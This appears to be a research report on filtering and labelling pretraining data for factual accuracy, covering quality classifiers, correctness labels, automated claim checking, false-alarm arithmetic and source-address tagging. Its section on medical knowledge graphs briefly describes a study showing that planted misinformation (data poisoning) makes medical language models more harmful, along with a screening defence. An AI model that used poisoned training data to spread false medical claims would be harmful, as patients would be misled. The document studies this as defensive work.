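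Other developers have defined quality more broadly. In *Meta-rater* (2025), a large model graded about a million documents for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness, but not for accuracy. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a classifier trained on grades that reflected accuracy as well as clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness. But with a single overall score, a well-written document can rate highly despite errors.

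### Testing a filter against factuality

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether quality scores track factual accuracy. They used a 2018 list of news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for factuality, and collected about 9,900 articles from high-rated outlets and 7,700 from low-rated ones. They then scored every article with their copy of GPT-3's quality filter. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085), and many articles from low-rated outlets scored high.

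A result that misses significance can hide a real difference if the samples are small, but these were large. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test they used looks for the threshold at which the shares of articles above it differ most between the two groups. If D is that largest difference, and n and m are the numbers of articles, then approximately

p = 2 exp[−2D²nm/(n + m)].

With p = 0.085, n = 9,900 and m = 7,700, D is 0.019. So whatever threshold a developer set, the shares of the two groups passing the filter would have differed by at most about two percentage points.

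Their other results suggest why. In opinion pieces from American high school newspapers, the filter scored articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added nine points, and using "I", "we" or "you" took away five. An unreliable outlet that publishes long, impersonal articles about elections has the features that raise these scores. The filter also gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas, so it affects whose writing enters a corpus as well as which subjects do. The filter's scores for English-language exam essays had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on which question the student had answered.

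The test has two important limits. The ratings apply to outlets, and even a poor outlet publishes many accurate articles, so the test would understate a filter's ability to recognise false ones. The test also covered only news. The filter was nearly useless for separating reliable news from unreliable news, but it might do better at separating encyclopedias from content farms, which differ more in style.

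FineWeb-Edu and DCLM define good text differently, so the result may not carry over to them. The test would be easy to repeat because both classifiers are public. Using the articles that Eldifrawi and colleagues labelled individually would avoid the problem of giving every article from an outlet the same label.

### Why high scores do not show accuracy

The evidence on newer filters is less direct. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested three classifiers, including FineWeb-Edu's, on pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia. In their summary, they report that FineWeb-Edu's classifier reversed its decision on about 7% of the pages; in their detailed results, the figure is 6% at the usual threshold of 3. At a stricter threshold of 4, about 1% of the rewritten pages still passed. Rewriting also raised the classifier's scores in all 26 subject areas they examined.

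A tidy, well-organised page may be easier to learn from than a cluttered one, which is a fair reason for the classifier to give it a higher educational score, but not a reason to label it true.

The same preference makes it hard to use one classifier to check another. *It's All Training* (2026) trained models on SYNTH, a corpus written entirely by language models, which had scored well with a grader called Propella-1. To test whether that score only reflected a preference for encyclopedic style, the paper used FineWeb-Edu's classifier to score 100 English documents from each of six corpora. SYNTH came first again, with an average of 2.23 out of 5. But FineWeb-Edu's classifier also favours encyclopedic style, so style could still explain both results. The check also did not measure how many of SYNTH's statements are true.

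Developers mostly trust these filters because models trained on the selected pages do better on benchmarks. To find out why, Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly selective parts of a large web corpus, using several sets of good examples, and tested them on easy science questions. Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter. For every set except the benchmark's own questions, however, the models got better at predicting the good examples at first and then got worse. With two of the sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the good examples less well than a model trained without any filter. If accuracy had risen because the selected pages resembled the good examples, the models should also have become better at predicting those examples as the filter became stricter.

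This follows from the formula for the score. A strict filter keeps the pages least like the ordinary web, so it matches only the part of the good set that is also unlike the ordinary web. In these experiments, that part happened to be the most similar to the benchmark. To test how far this effect extends, Nait Saada and colleagues used a filter to select 20% of the crawl and treated those pages as a new, very large set of good examples. A model trained directly on that set answered 50.1% of the science questions correctly. They then used the set as the good examples for a second classifier and kept the top 1% of what it selected. A model trained on those pages scored 53.8%.

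They also tried a stricter definition of quality, under which a model trained on the cleaner of two bodies of text should predict the dirtier one at least as well as a model trained on the dirtier one does. This mostly held when they made text dirty by shuffling the words in some documents, but not when they sorted pages by quality score. They conclude that the filters remove bad data and bring the rest closer to the benchmarks, and that the scores should not be taken to show more than that. The models were small, and the gains do have some meaning because science questions test some knowledge. But a filter could produce the same gains by removing spam and favouring textbook-like prose, without separating true explanations from false ones.

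Some of the gain may come from leaked benchmark questions rather than from knowledge. *Gaperon* tests how different classifiers rank benchmark questions hidden in a large web corpus, and argues that DCLM's classifier raises the share of leaked questions in the selected data. A model that has seen the questions will score higher even if the rest of its corpus is no more accurate.

### Essential-Web's correctness label

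*ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* gives each of its 23.6 billion documents twelve labels, including subject, page type and reasoning depth. One of them, "technical correctness", is the closest thing to a truth label at web scale. Its levels, in shortened form, are as follows.

| Level | What the document shows |
|---|---|
| Technically flawed | Significant errors that undermine the content |
| Partially correct | Some correct material, with errors, gaps or wrong terms |
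| Mostly correct | Minor flaws or incomplete explanations |
| Highly correct | Precise definitions and accurate, clear explanations, with minimal errors at most |
| Exceptionally correct | Flawless content, formal proofs, precise calculations and mastery of the subject |

A sixth option, "indeterminate", is for documents with too little context to judge. The scale mixes truth with completeness and rigour, so a low grade can mean that a page is wrong or only that it leaves things out. A notice that a library closes at six may be true, but it lacks the definitions, proofs or calculations needed for the top grade. A page of sound health advice would also be unlikely to get a grade above "highly correct".

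The company, Essential AI, produced the labels in two steps. A teacher model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, labelled about 105 million documents. The company then trained a student model with half a billion parameters on a sample of these labels and ran it over the whole corpus. To see whether the labels were consistent, it compared both models with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a variant of Cohen's kappa. This statistic corrects the observed agreement P_o for the agreement P_e that one would expect by chance:

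κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A model could give a document up to two labels in each category, and a single shared label counted as agreement.

| Compared with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Random documents | Science and technology documents |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, correctness | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Student, correctness | 0.72 | 0.75 |
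| Teacher, broad subject | 0.88 | 0.92 |

For the teacher, correctness had the lowest agreement of all twelve categories, much lower than agreement on what a page is about. The same was true of DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model that the company also considered as a teacher, so the difficulty seems to lie more in the task than in one model's weakness.

The student agreed with the outside models more than its teacher did, which is odd because it learned only from the teacher's labels. Training on millions of examples may have smoothed out some of the teacher's inconsistencies. But on the science and technology documents, the agreement expected by chance also rose, from 55% with the teacher to 78% with the student. This can happen when a model gives most documents the same one or two labels, or often gives two labels at once. Either pattern would make the label less useful for sorting pages,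 even when agreement is high.

Agreement among language models is also weak evidence of accuracy, because the models can share errors. Essential AI asked six people to label 1,150 documents, and each person agreed more with the language models than with the other people. But these people labelled only subject, type of page, reasoning depth and education level. The company did not compare its correctness labels with people's judgements.

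Labelling the corpus took about 90,000 GPU-hours, or roughly a week on 512 processors. Per document, that is

90,000 × 3,600 seconds / 23.6 billion = 0.014 seconds,

or 14 milliseconds for all twelve labels. The student was about 50 times as fast as the teacher, which would have needed more than four million GPU-hours. Most of the gain came from combining a smaller model with shorter output, an average of 51 tokens instead of 791. The company also trained the student to work without written instructions. The short output left no room for the student to write out its reasons before giving a grade. At the earlier guess of 20 claims per document, the student spent less than a millisecond on each claim.

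The company used the label to build a medical corpus, keeping documents in the top two levels of correctness that also met conditions on subject, page type and reasoning. It then continued training a 2.3-billion-parameter model on this corpus and tested it on medical questions. The model scored 29.5% on one set of exam questions, no better than the 31.0% of a model trained on DCLM's general web data. When the company also applied DCLM's classifier to the medical corpus, the score rose to 39.2%. On another exam, where guessing gives about 25%, the scores were 28.1%, 25.9% and 30.1%, in the same order. The label may have contributed to these gains, but its effect is unknown because the company ran no experiment that removed it and kept the other conditions.

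### What a model can judge from the page alone

A grader that has only the page can still find some errors, such as two paragraphs that contradict each other, a column of figures that does not add up to the stated total, or a calculation that mixes up grams and milligrams. It can also use signs of reliability, such as whether the page names its sources or is meant to sell something. These signs are evidence about the kind of page rather than about any particular claim, and a careful liar can imitate them.

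For everything else, the grader has to compare the page with what it learned in training. This works best for claims that many sources discuss. A large model would probably classify the health page's statement about antibiotics as a myth, because many pages debunk it. A model with half a billion parameters can store far fewer facts. The outdated peanut advice and the disputed zinc claim are harder, because judging them requires current knowledge of the evidence.

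Graders of this kind cannot check some claims. Suppose the page also said that a local clinic gave 340 flu vaccinations in October 2003. That number may appear nowhere else on the web, and a false figure of 430 would look just as plausible. Graders have the same problem with invented quotations, events that took place after their training, and most figures from little-known studies. A grader also learns the errors in its training corpus, so it may give a poor grade to a page that corrects a common myth.

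Verdicts can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), GPT-4o and other models judged the factuality of 200 examples from SlimPajama, a large web corpus. The proportion of each verdict varied widely between prompts, both with and without a reference text. A developer who labels billions of pages with one prompt would therefore apply one level of strictness to the whole corpus, and another reasonable prompt might have labeled many pages differently. Looking up evidence for each claim, which the next section covers, removes some of these limits but costs much more.

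### Useful pages that filters discard

A filter can also make a model less accurate by removing good pages. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian company Yandex, gives unusually direct evidence of this. Its developers found that a smaller model with a search engine answered short factual questions much better than a larger model without one. The answers were evidently on the web, so either the relevant pages were missing from the training corpus or the larger model had not learned from them.

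The developers searched for pages that helped to answer their benchmark questions, confirmed in training experiments that adding these pages raised scores, and looked for them in their corpus. Among the top five useful results, 35% had survived the final selection, 24% had been in the raw corpus until a filter discarded them, and 41% had never been in it. The filters had therefore discarded about four in ten of the useful pages that the company had collected. The developers used these pages only for diagnosis and kept them out of the final training data to avoid choosing data to fit the test.

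They then doubled the size of the raw corpus and rebuilt the filters. A large language model labelled several hundred thousand documents, and the team trained two classifiers on the labels, one with half a billion parameters and one with eight billion. The two did about equally well on ordinary measures of classification but ranked pages differently. The pages that the larger one scored above 0.8 gave the most consistent gains in training, and the smaller one had rejected some of them. Agreement with the labels was therefore a poor guide to which classifier would find the most useful pages. This is a reason to be cautious about the kappa scores above.

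Running the larger classifier on the entire corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours, so the team arranged its classifiers in a cascade. Models that need little compute run first, with thresholds low enough to let nearly all the useful pages through, and the large classifier scores only the roughly 5% of pages that remain. The cascade keeps about 95% of the relevant documents and uses less than a tenth of the compute. The 35% survival rate predates this change, so it does not describe the released model's corpus.

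Over a long training run, the improvements to the corpus together raised the score on a set of difficult factual questions by about five percentage points. The team credits most of this gain to better collection, better filtering and rewritten versions of the selected pages, but does not give separate figures for each.

In this pipeline, the developers judged whether their selection was "factual" by testing whether the chosen pages helped a model answer questions about facts. This test does not check that each page is true, so a page full of names and dates could pass with several of the dates wrong. It does offer some protection against errors, because human reviewers had checked the benchmark's answers and pages that contradicted them would tend to lower the score. That protection is weaker for facts outside the benchmark.

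Discarding useful pages does the most harm to rare facts. Losing 20 of 50 pages that explain that viruses cause colds changes little. But if only two pages give a minor poet's birthday, losing one leaves a fact that appears once in the corpus, the kind Kalai and colleagues expect models to get wrong. A developer who raises the threshold to keep out errors will probably lose some of these pages too.

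For Russian law, the team collected the articles of legal codes, identified repealed provisions, and left out acts no longer in force. A repealed article can be well worded and free of internal errors, so a classifier that sees only its text cannot tell that it is out of date.

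## Checking individual claims

A checker has to look beyond the page to find out that a legislature has repealed a law, or that paediatricians have changed their advice on peanuts. Human fact-checkers do this one claim at a time, and automated systems follow much the same steps.

### One sentence, two claims

Suppose the health page from 2004 contains the sentence "Colds come from viruses, and antibiotics shorten them."

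| Step | First claim | Second claim |
|---|---|---|
| Split the sentence | Viruses cause the common cold. | Antibiotics shorten the common cold. |
| Decide whether evidence could settle it | Yes | Yes |
| Find evidence | Medical references that name the viruses | Reviews of trials, a page on treating sinus infections, two pages that repeat the myth |
| Compare | All the passages support the claim | The reviews refute it, the myth pages support it, and the sinus page does neither |
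| Give a verdict | True | False |

Splitting is harder than it looks, because the program has to replace "them" with "colds" for the second claim to make sense on its own. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, work with atomic facts, which are short statements that each convey one piece of information and need no context. They had GPT-4o split 10,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 to 320 characters and got 89,300 atomic facts, or about nine per passage. At that density, a 750-word document would contain well over 100 claims, several times the 20 assumed earlier for an average web document. Most web pages are less dense than Wikipedia, but 20 is probably too low.

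Splitting also introduces errors. A filter picked out 1,880 of these facts that seemed to conflict with something else in Wikipedia. Annotators compared them with the original passages and dropped those that misrepresented the text, which left 955. Splitting is much more accurate overall than this suggests, because the filter was more likely to pick out garbled facts, which conflict with other text more often than sound ones do.

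In the second step, the checker sets aside statements that no evidence could settle, such as "colds are miserable". Advice is harder to classify. "Parents should keep peanuts away from small children" becomes checkable only when someone restates it as a dated claim about what guidelines recommend. Without the date, an accurate report of the advice in 2000 would read as a false statement about current advice.

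Most of the work in checking a claim is searching for evidence. CLAIRE, the system that Semnani and colleagues built, lets a language model alternate between searching and reasoning for up to ten steps, retrieving 15 passages per search. It can also look up an unfamiliar term or work out which of two people with the same name a passage refers to. Checking a claim this way involves far more work than running a quality classifier. If each check took only one second on one GPU, the 472 billion claims estimated earlier for Essential AI's corpus would take 131 million GPU-hours, nearly 1,500 times as many as the company used for all twelve of its labels.

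A model compares the claim with each passage and decides whether the passage supports it, refutes it or contains too little information to do either. If the passages disagree, the voting problem returns, and the checker must estimate which sources are reliable and which copied from others.

Some systems check a claim through a series of questions instead of comparing passages with the whole claim. In Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya's *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), one model writes a question about the claim, a second answers it from the evidence, and the first then writes a follow-up question. For the antibiotics claim, the first question might be what causes colds, and the next whether antibiotics act on viruses. When the questions cover the whole claim, a third model gives the verdict. Allowing more than ten questions brought little or no improvement.

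### Verdicts from human fact-checkers

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, uses six verdicts: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false and "pants on fire", which it reserves for the most blatant falsehoods. A scale like this suits a politician's statement that is accurate but leaves out something important, but it works less well for the sentence about colds because "half true" does not show which part is wrong.

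People who apply such a scale agree fairly well. Shukla and colleagues had three annotators label 200 claims that PolitiFact had checked, and agreement among the annotators and PolitiFact gave a kappa of 0.71. They merged the two lowest ratings, leaving five, with about equally many claims for each. Chance agreement is therefore about 20%, and a kappa of 0.71 means that two verdicts on the same claim matched about 77% of the time. Some of the mismatches were probably small, because this kappa counts "true" against "mostly true" as the same disagreement as "true" against "false". But the annotators worked from evidence that PolitiFact had gathered. Organisations that search separately may find different evidence or read the claim differently, so they could well agree less.

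A verdict also comes after the claim, sometimes long after the claim has spread. This matters little for old web pages, but a recent claim can enter a monthly crawl before anyone has checked it. A developer would therefore have to label stored pages as new verdicts appear.

Many fact-checkers add code called ClaimReview to their articles so that software can read their verdicts. It records the claim, who checked it and what they concluded. UTS (2025), an Australian university, reports that the Poynter Institute, an American journalism organisation, counted more than 250,000 tagged fact-checks. That is about one for every 1.9 million claims estimated to be in Essential AI's corpus. *The web just got a little harder to trust*, by the British fact-checker Full Fact, mentions that it used Google's money to develop tools that spot repeats of claims it has already checked, so that each verdict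 can be reused.

ClaimReview has since lost its most prominent use, in Google's search results. Google (2025) announced in June that it would retire several little-used displays, and by September it had phased out the one for ClaimReview. The format is still an open standard that any search engine can read, and Poynter (2025) reports that some fact-checkers also use it to supply verdicts to chatbots. But fact-checkers now have less reason to add the code, and they may have less money for fact-checking. *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026) reports from their annual conference in June 2026 that they were under financial strain and facing obstacles from governments. A later section covers the disputes over their authority.

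### Why fact-check archives are a biased sample

PolitiFact says its reporters look for "viral, inaccurate claims" and prioritize the news and subjects such as elections and immigration. This is a sensible use of a small staff, since checking undisputed facts, such as that viruses cause colds, wouldn't help readers. Because of this selection, its archive mostly contains claims that spread widely and looked wrong to a journalist. Even the true claims in it are unusual, because somebody had a reason to doubt them.

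Such an archive can't show how much of the web is false, and a classifier trained on it will expect too many falsehoods. Suppose 60% of the claims in an archive are false, compared with 5% on the web, and the classifier gives a web claim an 80% chance of being false. That is odds of 4 to 1. To correct for the different shares, one multiplies the odds by

(0.05/0.95) / (0.60/0.40) = 0.035,

which gives odds of 0.14 to 1, or a 12% chance of being false. The claim is probably true after all.

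This correction works only if false claims in the archive resemble false claims elsewhere, and likewise for true ones. That is unlikely because of how fact-checkers choose claims to check. A classifier could do well on the archive by learning that claims about immigration in viral posts are usually false, but that wouldn't help it judge a twenty-year-old page about children's colds. A page's absence from the archives doesn't indicate that it is accurate either, since Google's fact-check database contained nothing about most of the doubtful domains in CRED-1.

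### How accurate automated checkers are

Accuracy alone says little about a checker when false claims are rare, so researchers usually report precision, the share of flagged claims that really are false, and recall, the share of false claims that the checker flags. The F1 score combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

*MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 2,116 Chinese medical texts. Half were correct, and the other half each contained one error, such as listing "intermittent cardiac arrest" among the symptoms of varicose veins. The texts came from a company's unpublished collection, so the models had probably not seen them in training. Without extra reasoning instructions or retrieved evidence, the best model scored an F1 of 0.71 at deciding whether a text contained an error, compared with 0.75 for medical professionals.

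These scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that flagged every text would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. Several well-known models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about the same. But He and colleagues deliberately made the test difficult by discarding texts that all seven of their screening models judged correctly. The professionals' score shows how hard the remaining texts were. Models should perform better on ordinary medical pages, and they have improved since 2025.

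Models also had trouble finding the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro located 83% of the errors, but fewer than half of the errors it flagged were real. When several copies of a model debated a text, they found more errors but also rejected more statements that were correct, which He and colleagues call "over-criticism". Models did substantially better on both tasks when given relevant reference texts. But those references came from the same collection as the test, and a search of the open web would rarely find such a close match.

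CLAIRE did about as well on a different task, deciding whether a Wikipedia fact contradicts something elsewhere in Wikipedia. It classified 69.3% of the test facts correctly, compared with 59.0% for calling every fact consistent. Its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen inconsistent fact a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one, was 75.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

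Other tests can make checkers look too good by including the answer in the evidence. Researchers often take evidence from fact-check articles, which contain sentences such as "this photo doesn't show it". Shukla and colleagues removed these hints by hand from PolitiFact's articles on 2,982 claims and kept only facts that were available before the check. The three small models they tested then scored 22% lower on average, measured by F1 averaged over the five verdicts. The hints took up 25% of the text for false claims and 10% for true ones, so even their share of the text was a clue. A search of the open web can also return a finished fact-check. That is useful when one exists, but it doesn't show how the checker would handle a claim that nobody has checked.

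Any checker will have trouble with claims that no other source mentions. A search for the number of flu vaccinations at a local clinic in 2003, for example, would probably find only the page that states it. Rejecting all such claims would discard the rare facts that are hardest to replace, while accepting them would let through any falsehood that nobody else has written about. The accurate label is "not enough information", but a developer still has to decide what to do with these claims.

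An old passage can make an outdated claim look well supported. For example, a search about peanuts and allergies returns the advice from 2000 as well as the current guidelines. Semnani and colleagues found that their system also made the opposite mistake, reporting a contradiction between two facts that were each true at different times. It made related mistakes with rounded numbers, translated titles and people who share a name.

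A checker that searches the web can still be misled by the web's errors. The results can include copies of the page it is checking, so the page ends up being used as evidence for itself. If the model that compares the passages learned the same false claim in training, it may also give the copies more weight than the correction.

The wording of the task also affects whether a model challenges a false claim. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, with false statements in five languages. Some prompts asked directly whether a statement was true, while others asked for study resources or academic papers about it. Only 65.3% of answers to the second kind of prompt challenged the statement at all, and most models did so less often than when asked to verify it. The experiment concerned conversations with users, but it suggests that a model grading a page for general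 quality could overlook an error it would catch if asked about that claim.

### When most flags are false alarms

Even an accurate checker raises many false alarms when most claims are true. Suppose 5% of claims are false and a checker is right 90% of the time on both true and false claims. Out of 1,000 claims, it flags 45 of the 50 false ones and 95 of the 950 true ones, so only about a third of the 140 flagged claims are false. If a developer deletes every flagged claim, the share of false claims falls from 5% to about 0.6%, but the developer also loses a tenth of the true claims.

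In general, precision is

ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − t)],

where p is the share of claims that are false, s is the share of false claims the checker flags and t is the share of true claims it passes. The table gives the precision for checkers that are equally accurate on true and false claims.

| Share of claims that are false | 90% accurate | 95% accurate | 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 16% | 50% |
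| 5% | 32% | 50% | 84% |
| 20% | 69% | 83% | 96% |
| 40% | 86% | 93% | 99% |

If a checker's error rate equals the share of claims that are false, half of its flags are wrong. For most of its flags to be correct, its error rate must be lower than that share. Good text contains few false claims, and none of the systems above comes close to a low enough error rate on its test.

The last row suggests that developers could use source ratings to decide which sites to check first. In the invented example of a source filter, 40% of the claims on poorly rated sites were false. A 90% accurate checker would flag 42 out of every 100 claims there, and 36 of those would be false. Removing the flagged claims would eliminate most of the errors and keep 54 of the 60 true claims, while dropping the sites entirely would lose all 60.

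Another option is to check the flagged claims again. If a second checker with the same accuracy made independent mistakes, it would also flag about 40 of the 45 false claims and about 10 of the 95 true ones, so four out of five claims flagged twice would be false. But two language models often make the same mistakes, which would reduce the gain. The true claims they both flag will tend to be surprising, recent or little-known facts, since these have the least support in the models' training data.

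*Using Machine Learning–Based Approaches for the Detection and Classification of Human Papillomavirus* (2021) trained a neural network to find vaccine misinformation in Reddit posts. In its test, the network caught 62% of the misinformation, but 59% of the posts it flagged were false alarms. Current language models are much better at interpreting text than that network, but their false alarms accumulate in the same way.

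### Checking against a medical knowledge graph

A developer can avoid some of the web's errors by checking claims against a reference that experts maintain. One such reference is a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) used biomedical knowledge graphs to screen the output of medical language models. They proposed this defence after showing that planted misinformation can make such models more harmful (a later section describes the experiment).

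The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content, which is its recall, and had an F1 of 85.7%. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives the precision:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.857 × 0.919 / (1.838 − 0.857) = 0.80.

About one flag in five was therefore a false alarm. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) gives the precision as 81.3%, but combining that precision with the same recall would give an F1 of 86.3%, so 80% fits the original figures better.

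The F1 is higher than the best in *MedFact*, but the two tests are too different to compare directly. Precision depends on how much of the test material is harmful. If half of it was harmful, the screen must have flagged about 23% of the harmless material. With the same error rates, only 18% of its flags would be correct on text that is 5% harmful.

A curated graph is less likely than a language model to repeat a popular myth, because its contents do not depend on how often web pages repeat a claim. But its coverage is incomplete, so a screen that treats every missing relationship as an error will reject new findings until someone adds them to the graph. A simple link between two terms also poorly represents the claim about zinc, where trials disagree, or advice that depends on a patient's age. Most web pages are not about medicine, so a developer would also need comparable references for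 history, law and other subjects.

### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Wikipedia covers far more subjects than any expert database, and many claim checkers use it as their reference. Semnani and colleagues measured how often its statements contradict each other. They sampled 700 atomic facts at random from the November 2024 English edition and checked them with CLAIRE, a system that flags possible contradictions. CLAIRE flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of these contradicted something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%, which corresponds to between 37.6 million and 121.9 million facts across the whole encyclopedia. The true rate is probably higher, because nobody searched for contradictions that CLAIRE had missed.

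According to one article, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in another article dates the title to 1492, the year he was born. A checker would call the 1515 date true if it found the first article and false if it found only the table.

The 3.3% figure is not Wikipedia's error rate, because a contradiction shows that at least one of two statements is wrong but not which one. If one of the two is usually right, fewer than 3.3% of facts would be wrong because of these contradictions, but there would also be errors that no other article contradicts. Many of the contradictions are minor. In a separate collection of 331 inconsistent facts from important articles, 55% involved numbers, and 23% were differences of a single unit, often in a date. Semnani and colleagues found more contradictions in history than in mathematics or technology,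 but the rates they give for individual subjects are all well above 3.3%, so the order of the subjects is more informative than the rates themselves.

These contradictions also affect the tests used to measure claim checkers. FEVEROUS is a widely used set of claims with evidence from Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues found that 7.3% of the claims it labels as supported are contradicted elsewhere in Wikipedia. A checker that finds the contradicting passage and calls the claim false is marked wrong, even if that passage is correct. Once a checker agrees with more than 90% of the labels, further gains on such a test may partly reflect finding the same passages as the annotators.

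CLAIRE was more useful as an assistant than its accuracy suggests. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent half an hour looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE, and half an hour on another article with any other tools they liked. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE. Nearly half of its flags in the random sample were false alarms, but an editor who reads the evidence can dismiss those. A program that deleted every flagged statement from a training corpus would have removed 21 sound facts along with the 23 inconsistent ones, and some of those 23 were probably correct, with the error in the statement they contradicted.

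## Using labels in pretraining: removing, reweighting, tagging and rewriting

Deleting flagged statements is the simplest use of a truth label. Reweighting, tagging and rewriting keep more of the text.

| Use | Text that enters training | Change to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Everything except the rejected text | Rejected text has a weight of 0 |
| Reweighting | All of it, with some documents repeated | Repeated text has a higher weight |
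| Tagging | All of it, with a label at the top of each document | The model predicts each token from the label as well as from the preceding text |
| Rewriting | New versions of some documents | The model learns to predict the new wording |

### Removal and reweighting

Ordinary pretraining gives every token the same importance. Removal and reweighting change this by giving each document i a weight w_i:

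L = −Σ w_i log p̂(x_i) / Σ w_i n_i,

where n_i is the number of tokens in the document and log p̂(x_i) is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives them. A weight of 0 removes the document. A weight of 7 has roughly the same effect as seven copies, which is how Olmo 3's developers treat their highest-scoring pages. Weights can also apply to single tokens. If the health page's sentence about antibiotics had a weight of 0, the model would still read it as context for the rest of the page, but would get no direct training in writing it.

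The weights carry over into the mixture formula. If source type s supplies a share π_s of the text that matches a question, the best-fitting probability of answer a becomes

q(a) = Σ w_s π_s P(a | s) / Σ w_s π_s, summed over source types s.

The table applies this to the earlier invented example of encyclopedic pages (right 95% of the time), forums (50%) and content farms (20%).

| Treatment | Encyclopedic share of training text | Probability of the correct answer |
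|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.50 |
| Remove content farms | 29% | 0.63 |
| Repeat encyclopedic pages seven times | 64% | 0.75 |
| Both | 74% | 0.83 |

No choice of weights can raise the probability above 0.95, the accuracy of the best source. Reweighting with bad labels lowers the probability. If a developer mistakenly repeated the content farms' text seven times, it would fall to 0.31.

Removing pages and repeating pages both reduce coverage. The Yandex team's audit showed how many useful pages a filter can discard. Repetition also leaves pages out when the length of training is fixed. Seven copies of the encyclopedic pages make the matching text 2.2 times as long, so a run of the original length can include only 45% of it. A forum page would then have a 45% chance of entering training. As with filtering, rare facts would be the most likely to be lost.

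Another possible drawback is that the training data contains fewer of the falsehoods the model will later have to recognise. People will still ask whether antibiotics shorten a cold, and an assistant with retrieval will still find pages that say they do. Pages debunking the myth also describe it, but a careless claim filter might delete them because they quote the false statement. They also don't show what an unreliable page looks like, which an assistant needs to know when it reads search results. Schuster and colleagues found that repeated claims could override a model's preference for credible sources, and that instructions in the prompt did too little to prevent this. Combining such instructions with fine-tuning worked better.

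Few experiments, if any, have removed false text from a pretraining corpus and measured whether the model became more accurate. The closest evidence comes from filtering by quality score. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on text from DataComp-LM. A model trained on 160 billion tokens scored 35.2% on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. Another, trained only on documents in the top 70% by quality score, scored 37.8%. But a third, trained on 240 billion tokens without the filter, also scored 37.8%. With 817 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, and the researchers trained each model only once. The filter may have helped a little, but the experiment can't establish that it did.

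Keeping falsehoods out of training data may work better than correcting them later. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false documents, then tested them with direct questions and with a game in which the answers to factual questions determine which card to choose. Training on truthful corrections restored the right answers to the direct questions, but not the right choices in the game. Testing only with direct questions could therefore miss some of the harm from false documents and some of the benefit of removing them.

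### Source addresses as tags

Tagging keeps all the text, so it avoids the loss of coverage. In the method that Gao and colleagues call Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown, or MeCo, each document in the first 90% of training starts with the address of its website, such as "en.wikipedia.org". The loss for a document becomes

L = −Σ log p̂(x_t | m, x_1 … x_(t−1)), summed over the tokens of the document,

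where m is the address. The sum leaves out the address itself, so the model reads it but gets no training in predicting it. In early trials, training on the address tokens slightly lowered benchmark scores.

The last 10% of training, called the "cooldown", uses plain documents because users will not normally begin their questions with a web address. Without it, a model trained with an address on every document averaged 50.3 on ten benchmarks when tested without addresses, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training and 56.7 for MeCo. Mixing in plain documents from the beginning, still as 10% of the total, gave 56.4.

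The 56.7 came from the 1.6-billion-parameter model after 160 billion tokens. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so Gao and colleagues report that training with the addresses took a third less data. They also trained models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, the largest on only 80 billion tokens. The average rose at every size, and by more in the three larger models than in the smallest, although the gain did not grow steadily with size. It also rose on two other corpora, C4 and RefinedWeb.

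Most of MeCo's gain came from two of the ten benchmarks. Its scores rose by a total of 10 points, including 5.2 on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and 3.3 on TruthfulQA. The other eight scores rose by about 0.2 on average, though three fell. TruthfulQA, where MeCo scored 38.5% against 35.2%, is the closest of the ten to a test of factual accuracy. That result has the same weaknesses as the comparison with filtering, and is only 0.7 points above the scores for filtering and for longer training.

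Gao and colleagues also put web addresses before test questions. The address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, raised the MeCo model's score on common-sense questions from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. Addresses the researchers invented, such as "factquizmaster.com", raised the model's average over all ten tests from 56.7 to 57.2 but made almost no difference to a model trained without tags. These results fit the mixture formula, in which evidence about the source changes how much weight each part of the corpus gets.

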